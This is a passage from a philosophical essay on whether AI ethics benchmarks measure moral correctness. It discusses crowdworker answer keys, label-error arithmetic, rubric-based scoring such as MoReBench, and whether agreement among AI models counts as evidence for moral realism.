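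LaCroix argues that using moral dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake, because philosophers design them to have no right answer. Philosophers use a pair of cases such as Switch and Footbridge to bring out a conflict between theories or intuitions, and an answer key would treat that conflict as settled. Ross might reply that a hard case has a right answer but that we often can't tell what it is. That would hardly help a benchmark, since nobody could fill in the key with any confidence. The argument hardly applies to most of ETHICS, because its builders deliberately left dilemmas out.

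### Crowdworkers as a moral standard

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, reject the idea that average opinion can stand in for ethics, however carefully researchers collect it. They see ethics as a continuing process in which people argue, dissent and change accepted norms. A model such as Delphi can at best reproduce the opinions of one population at one time. An average of opinions in a slave society would have given the first abolitionists little weight and left out their arguments.

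They also question whose judgements were collected. Mechanical Turk workers supplied the judgements in all of Delphi's data sources. Where the builders recorded the workers' backgrounds, most were white and American. Three of the five sources took all or much of their material from a single Reddit forum, so agreement between two of these datasets is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the labels were not about morality. For example, Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", but doing so is unwise and wrongs nobody.

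Convergentists can accept most of this, because they also value agreement reached through debate. They would disagree with Talat and colleagues about whether debate can produce results worth recording. The debate over slavery produced the result that slavery is wrong, and an answer key is better for including it. The key would need a date and regular revision, and the people who maintain it would have to treat dissent as a possible sign of error in the key.

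Talat and colleagues also deny that a system like Delphi merely describes opinion. A moral judgement ranks some acts or states of the world above others, so a system that produces them is prescribing, whatever its builders intended. Jiang and colleagues reply that the World Values Survey reports the moral opinions of thousands of people without endorsing them. The comparison would be fair if Delphi had answered that most American crowdworkers would call an act wrong, but it answered "It's wrong", which a reader could easily take as advice. Benchmarks that label the majority's answer "correct" have a milder form of the same problem, which their builders could avoid by labelling it "the majority's answer".

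Talat and colleagues also doubt that a single model of morality can do justice to diverse moral perspectives. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers, too, start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. That is a reasonable defence of collecting conflicting judgements. But in this process, known as reflective equilibrium, people resolve conflicts by considering reasons, and Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way theories of reflective equilibrium require.

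### Two philosophers relabel ETHICS

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, checked the answer key by relabelling 100 random items from each of the deontology, virtue ethics and utilitarianism categories. In the utilitarianism category, they disagreed with the crowdworkers' label on 19% of the pairs. Given the sample size, the rate of disagreement across the whole category could plausibly be from about 12% to 28%.

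They also found faults in the questions. They judged that 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context before anyone could answer them correctly. A model could also get 18% of the deontology items right just by knowing what is physically impossible.

The disagreement over labels is large enough to affect how to read a score. A model that agreed with the two philosophers on every pair in their sample would score 81%. A model that scored 95% on that sample would have to side with the crowdworkers against the philosophers on at least 14 of the 100 pairs. The disagreement is probably due in part to the rule for this category, which let four workers outvote three. If 60% of people would rank a pair one way, the majority in a random group of seven will rank it the other way 29% of the time. Missing context may also have caused some of the disagreements.

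The philosophers were not necessarily right about all 19 pairs. They describe their labels as more expert than the crowdworkers', and that claim has some merit for questions about duty. But the utilitarianism items asked which of two experiences a typical American would find more pleasant, and studying ethics gives no obvious advantage in answering that.

It is also doubtful whether these items test utilitarianism. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin point out that only hedonistic utilitarians think pleasure and pain are all that matter, and that every major moral theory has room for rules, consequences and character. The theories differ in which of these they treat as basic. A rule utilitarian keeps to rules because following them has good consequences, so a model could answer the deontology items correctly by reasoning as a rule utilitarian. Ross and Moore would also have given the same answer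 about the accident victim. The builders selected verdicts that nearly everyone accepts, which removed most of the cases in which the theories give different answers.

Researchers could check some of the disputed pleasantness rankings independently, which is an advantage over the moral labels. They could ask people who have been through both experiences which was worse.

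## What a benchmark score shows under each view

A model's score on an ethics benchmark is the percentage of items on which its answers match the key. If a model scores 95% on ETHICS, whose key mostly records what small groups of crowdworkers agreed on, it can predict how such workers would judge similar items. Even an error theorist can accept this conclusion. To conclude that the model usually gives morally right answers, we need a further premise about the key, and each view requires a different one.

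A convergentist has to assume that most of the labels would stay the same if the workers were fully informed and reasoned without mistakes. On that assumption, the score supports the claim that the model mostly gives the answers ideal judges would give. A Rossian has to assume that the labels express considered convictions. Even then, the score mainly shows that the model gets easy verdicts right, because the builders left out cases in which the considerations are nearly equal. A model could get every easy verdict right and still give no weight to a promise that is outweighed. A realist who does not expect convergence needs some other reason to think the workers' judgements track the moral facts.

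For a relativist, a high score shows that the model's answers match the norms of the labellers' group. An answer key from American, British and Canadian workers can't show whether the answers also match another group's norms. A quasi-realist who calls the model's answers right endorses the attitudes behind the labels and has to defend them on moral grounds. An error theorist may still find the score useful, because a system that can predict what people will resent is easier to live with.

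On every view, the score measures a model's answers, which may differ from its conduct. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, distinguishes the ability to recognise moral reasons from the disposition to act on them. People can know what is right and still be disinclined to do it.

### How a more accurate model can get a lower score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, each with two possible answers, and its answer key is right on 950 of them. One model copies the key. Another gives the right answer 98% of the time and is no more likely to be wrong where the key is wrong than anywhere else.

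| | Copying model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 950 items where the key is right | 950 | 931 |
| Matches on the 50 items where the key is wrong | 50 | 1 |
| Score | 100% | 93.2% |
| Right answers | 95% | 98% |

The independent model makes 30 fewer mistakes but scores nearly seven points lower. It is marked wrong on 68 items, but on 49 of those its answer is right and the answer key is wrong.

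More generally, a model that departs from the key loses a right answer if the key was right and gains one if the key was wrong. The score alone does not show which happened, so it only sets limits on how accurate the model can be. With a key that is 95% right, the limits are:

| Score | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 95% |
| 93% | 88% | 98% |
| 95% | 90% | 100% |
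| 98% | 93% | 97% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

A perfect model would score exactly 95%. Any model that scores higher must share some of the key's errors, because it differs from the key on fewer items than the key has wrong. A model whose score rises from 95% to 100% might therefore have become less accurate, even though the rise would look like progress.

Nobody knows how accurate any real ethics key is, so researchers can't correct a score in this way. But they can use the mismatches to check the key. If they sent the independent model's 68 mismatches to careful judges, the judges could find up to 49 of the key's 50 errors. The copying model has no mismatches to examine, so a developer who trains a model until it reproduces every label loses this way of checking the key.

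A convergentist would count a label in the answer key as an error if ideal judges would reject it, whereas a relativist would count it as an error if it misstates what the group's own norms require, perhaps because the workers overlooked a rule they accept.

### Why high agreement does not remove shared error

If benchmark builders keep only the items on which labellers strongly agree, they remove most of the errors that labellers make independently from the answer key, but few of the errors that labellers share.

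Suppose five people label each of 1,000 items. On 950 items, each person is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On the other 50, a common prejudice makes each person *wrong* with probability 0.9. The chance that at least four of the five give the more common answer is the same for both kinds of item:

0.9^5 + 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 ≈ 0.92

A filter that requires four matching labels therefore keeps about 92% of each kind. Stricter and looser rules give these results:

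| Rule for keeping an item | Items kept | Wrong labels from separate slips | Wrong labels from the prejudice | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five agree | 1,000 | 8 | 50 | 5.8% |
| At least four agree | 919 | Fewer than 1 | 46 | 5.0% |
| All five agree | 590 | Fewer than 1 | 30 | 5.0% |

Requiring unanimity discards two fifths of the items and leaves the error rate at 5%. Nearly all the remaining errors come from the prejudice. A model that has learned from the writing of similar people may well have the same prejudice, and would then resemble the copying model more than the independent one.

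In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found shared errors among nine AI models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' majority answer was right on 72% of 1,000 items. When all nine gave the same answer, as they did on 319 items, they were right 90.9% of the time. Equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. On the other 29 of those items, all nine gave the same wrong answer. The items were not about ethics, and "wrong" here means different from what most people said, so the study can't measure how often most people are wrong.

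Filtering also makes a score a poor guide to how a model will answer disputed questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models reproduced human judgements only where people largely agreed, and the match became much worse as disagreement grew. Their success on the agreed cases would therefore not have predicted how they answered the others. The mismatch doesn't mean that the models were wrong about the disputed cases, since divided opinion doesn't establish a correct answer.

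### What a convergentist and a Rossian would ask for

Each account suggests a different way of building a benchmark:

| | Convergentist | Rossian |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Questions on which facts or arguments could change people's minds, with the best case for each side | Pairs of cases that differ in one consideration, such as whether anyone made a promise |
| Labellers | People who gain from a practice and people who lose from it, in several societies | People who have thought the question through and answer before hearing what others think |
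| Scoring | More weight for labels that have survived criticism | Strict marking on which considerations count, and lenient marking on verdicts when they are nearly equal |

To apply the convergentist's scoring, benchmark builders could weight each item by how many labellers keep their answer after hearing objections. Suppose 95 out of 100 do so on one item, but only 55 out of 100 on another. A model's mismatch with the label would count heavily on the first item and hardly matter on the second. Whether this method works depends on who the labellers are. In a slave society, labellers who had all profited from slavery might have kept the answer permitting it despite every objection, and that answer would have received full weight.

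A Rossian could test a model on the case of the wedding and the sprained ankle, once where the guest has promised to attend and once where the guest has not. The model may be right to advise staying with the stranger both times. But when asked what the guest owes the friend afterwards, it should give different answers, because the guest has broken a promise in only one of the cases. The Rossian would take marks off if the model gave the same answer both times, and also if it presented its verdict as certain, since Ross would have called that verdict probable opinion.

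### Judging whether answers are reasonable

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 studies of language models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as labels from crowdworkers or experts. Only ten assessed whether a verdict fell within acceptable bounds. The paper argues that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems, and that ground truth is generally out of reach "outside of extreme cases". It adds that there is no obvious way to combine people's conflicting answers into one key, and cites List and Pettit's result that majority judgements can contradict each other.

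One proposal is to judge a model by whether it is reasonable, as people in a pluralistic society judge each other. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. For example, a model could do equally well whether it advised a guest to go to a wedding or to stay with a stranger.

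This avoids marking an answer wrong when good judges are divided, but somebody still has to decide which answers are acceptable. If builders ask what most people find reasonable, they are using agreement as an answer key again, though one that accepts more answers. Labellers are probably better at recognising indefensible answers than at choosing the best one, so this is some improvement. It would not have helped in a slave society where most free people thought owning slaves was reasonable.

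Consistency is the easiest part of reasonableness to test without an answer key. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine leading models in charge of simulated tasks, such as monitoring a chemical leak. They checked whether rewording the situation changed a model's decisions, and whether raising the stakes moved them steadily in one direction. No model behaved coherently in all three scenarios. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a certain action by up to 99 percentage points. A model like that can't be a reliable moral judge, whichever action is right. But consistency doesn't show that a model's judgements are right, since a slave owner who applied the slave code consistently would do well on most of this test.

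Training can also make a model more consistent without making its moral judgement any better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small model compare its own moral arguments and rewarded it for the ones it judged best. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. Yet when given each side of a conflict separately, it still agreed with whichever person was speaking in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Its score for picking the moral of a fable fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%.

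### Marking considerations instead of verdicts

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for marking a model's reasoning about dilemmas. In one item, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas, 23,018 in all. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations and assumptions, and another 24% how the considerations bear on each other. An AI model checks which criteria each response meets.

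Chiu and colleagues wanted a good argument to score well whichever conclusion it reached. To test this, one group of experts wrote strong arguments for one side of each of 30 dilemmas, and a second group wrote strong arguments for the other side. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55. These similar averages are weaker evidence of neutral scoring than they look, because the researchers chose at random which side the first group would defend in each dilemma. If every rubric favoured one side, each group would still have defended the favoured side about half the time, and the averages would have been similar. Comparing the two scores within each dilemma would be a better test.

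The benchmark still relies on agreement, though now among experts and mostly about considerations. One expert wrote each rubric and another reviewed and edited it. Someone reviewing an existing list is less likely to notice what is missing than someone writing their own, so agreement between the writer and reviewer is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts who wrote the same criteria separately.

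Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that models did not do very well on MoReBench partly because of the task and the rubrics. When they asked three leading models to write criteria for 100 dilemmas, as the philosophers had done, the models' criteria captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics. The same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the human criteria broke MoReBench's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After they had AI models rewrite those criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

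Zhu and Lazar's results show that models can name most of the considerations that philosophers name, but they probably overstate the models' ability. Four much smaller models captured between 81.2% and 86.2% of the human rubrics' content, and two of them did better than one of the leading models. Either these considerations are easy to name or the AI judge was lenient. Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the human ones. The judging is a particular worry here because GPT-5.4 helped to decide which considerations were unique, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, 4.44.

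Many of these extra considerations are also not the *prima facie* duties that interested Ross, though they may improve an answer. About 59% concerned practical wisdom, the framing of the problem, or uncertainty (for example, suggesting practical steps or separating facts from assumptions). Excluding these categories from both sides reduces the models' advantage from 2.26 to about 1.4.

### Right answers for different reasons

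A model can also give the majority's verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from ETHICS and had three people relabel each one. For some categories, people and models also chose the moral grounds for their verdicts from a list of ten, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and gratitude. The researchers adapted the list from Audi's version of Ross's duties.

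Three leading models matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of the items. Machidon and colleagues measured how far two judges agreed on grounds by dividing the number of grounds both chose by the number at least one chose. If one judge picks harm and promise-keeping, and the other picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. The average overlap between models and people was 0.350 on commonsense items and 0.235 on items about duties.

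People overlapped with each other by only 0.420 and 0.265, so those figures are not as low as they sound. The regular differences between models and people are stronger evidence. On items about duties, people cited promise-keeping more than any other ground, while models cited it less and gave more weight to harm, respect and justice. In one item, someone who is due to walk the dog refuses because they walked it yesterday. All three people rejected this excuse as irrelevant, while several models rejected it as morally wrong.

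Those models would get full marks on an ordinary benchmark, although a Rossian would want to know why they so rarely mentioned promises. The difference may partly reflect the labellers, who were drawn from a pool of only five people with broadly similar Central European backgrounds. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge.

### Predicting opinion and applying a theory

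Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, distinguish two tasks that benchmarks often confuse. The value problem is to predict how a certain population would answer a moral question. The norm problem is to validly derive a judgement from a moral theory's principles and the relevant facts. A model can solve either without solving the other. It might correctly predict that most people would stop for the accident victim, but fail to derive what any moral theory implies about the case. Or it might correctly derive a utilitarian verdict, but fail to predict that most people would reject it.

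Most existing benchmarks address the value problem. Kierans and colleagues want experts to compile data on what different theories require. They object that MoReBench lacks a clear account of how each theory applies, so a low score could mean that a model misunderstood a norm or that it misapplied one it understood.

Benchmarks for the norm problem would need fewer controversial assumptions than most ethics benchmarks. Whether a conclusion follows from a theory is a question of logic and interpretation, so even an error theorist can agree that it has a correct answer. A high score would show that a model can apply the theory, but it would be no evidence that the theory is true, because the model might apply a slave owner's principles equally well.

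### Which kind of scoring suits a Rossian

None of these researchers asks which method a Rossian should prefer, so we have to infer an answer from Ross's theory. MoReBench seems the best fit. It marks the considerations separately from the verdict and is designed to let opposite verdicts earn equally high marks, which suits cases too close for anyone to be sure which verdict is right.

A Rossian benchmark would mark some easy verdicts as well as considerations, because a model could list everything that matters about the accident and then advise leaving the victim in order to be on time for a trivial appointment. It would report the two scores separately. If one model recognises 95% of the considerations and gets 70% of the easy verdicts right, and another does the reverse, they have quite different faults, but both would average 82.5%.

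Machidon and colleagues' method would help a Rossian, because it shows which duties a model cites for a verdict. A Rossian would also want to know whether the labellers kept their choices after reflection. Snoswell and colleagues' acceptable range suits verdicts about the wedding, on which thoughtful people differ. A Rossian would not extend it to the basic duties, because a model that argued that promises count for nothing would be mistaken, however well it argued.

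The norm problem doesn't suit Ross's theory well. A utilitarian can in theory derive a verdict from one principle and the facts about everyone's happiness. Ross denied that any principle fixes how much each duty weighs, so on his view no one can validly derive a verdict about the wedding from the duties. A benchmark that required such a derivation would mark every Rossian answer as incomplete. A benchmark could still test whether a model identifies the promise as a reason to go.

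### Whether agreement among AI models is further evidence

If AI models from different companies all judge that an act is wrong, their agreement might add to the evidence from human agreement. The Effective Altruism Forum post *could we find evidence for moral realism* argues that agreement among very different minds, including AIs, would support both their shared moral judgements and moral realism. It also raises the objection that AIs may agree with us because they learned from human data.

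On some tests, models agree with each other more than people do. In Machidon and colleagues' study, any two of the three leading models gave the same label about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for two people. On commonsense items, the models' overlap on moral grounds was 0.687, compared with 0.420 among people. This agreement would be impressive if the models had reached their judgements independently.

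Studies of other subjects suggest that models don't err independently. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated among more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human ratings and similar architecture as causes. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of judges.

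Choosing models from different developers seems to help only a little. In one test in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Ding (2026) also warns, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, that models can agree because they share a bias or have memorised the same shortcut.

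The common causes may be even stronger in ethics. Models learn moral opinions from human writing, and their developers then train them to give answers that people approve of. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, concludes that the ethics of present systems is an extension of their designers' ethics. The models' agreement therefore adds little evidence once we know what people think. Suppose people agree on a judgement, and models trained on their writing will also agree on it with probability 0.97 if it is true and 0.96 if it is false. The models' agreement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, so someone who was already 80% confident in the judgement should become 80.2% confident.

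Models with shared training data do not always reach the same verdict. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that tested seven models on more than 10,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite the study as showing that models disagree with each other as well as with people. Lazar points out that the training data contains a great deal of bad moral reasoning, and asks why models learn to reason well from it. Their agreement might itself be some evidence of moral truth if they learn this because good arguments are more coherent than bad ones, but it mostly reflects the developers' approval if the cause is that developers reward the reasoning they like.

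An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could train several models only on texts from before the abolition of slavery, each on texts from a different society, without training them towards approved moral answers. They would then give the models testimony from enslaved people and the best arguments on each side. If most of the texts accepted slavery and the models still came to condemn it, copying common opinion would not explain their agreement. A convergentist could take this as some evidence that information and argument lead people, as well as models, away from accepting slavery. It would be weaker evidence for independent moral facts, since the models would have learned their moral concepts and ways of arguing from people. A Rossian would want to read the models' arguments and then think about slavery again.
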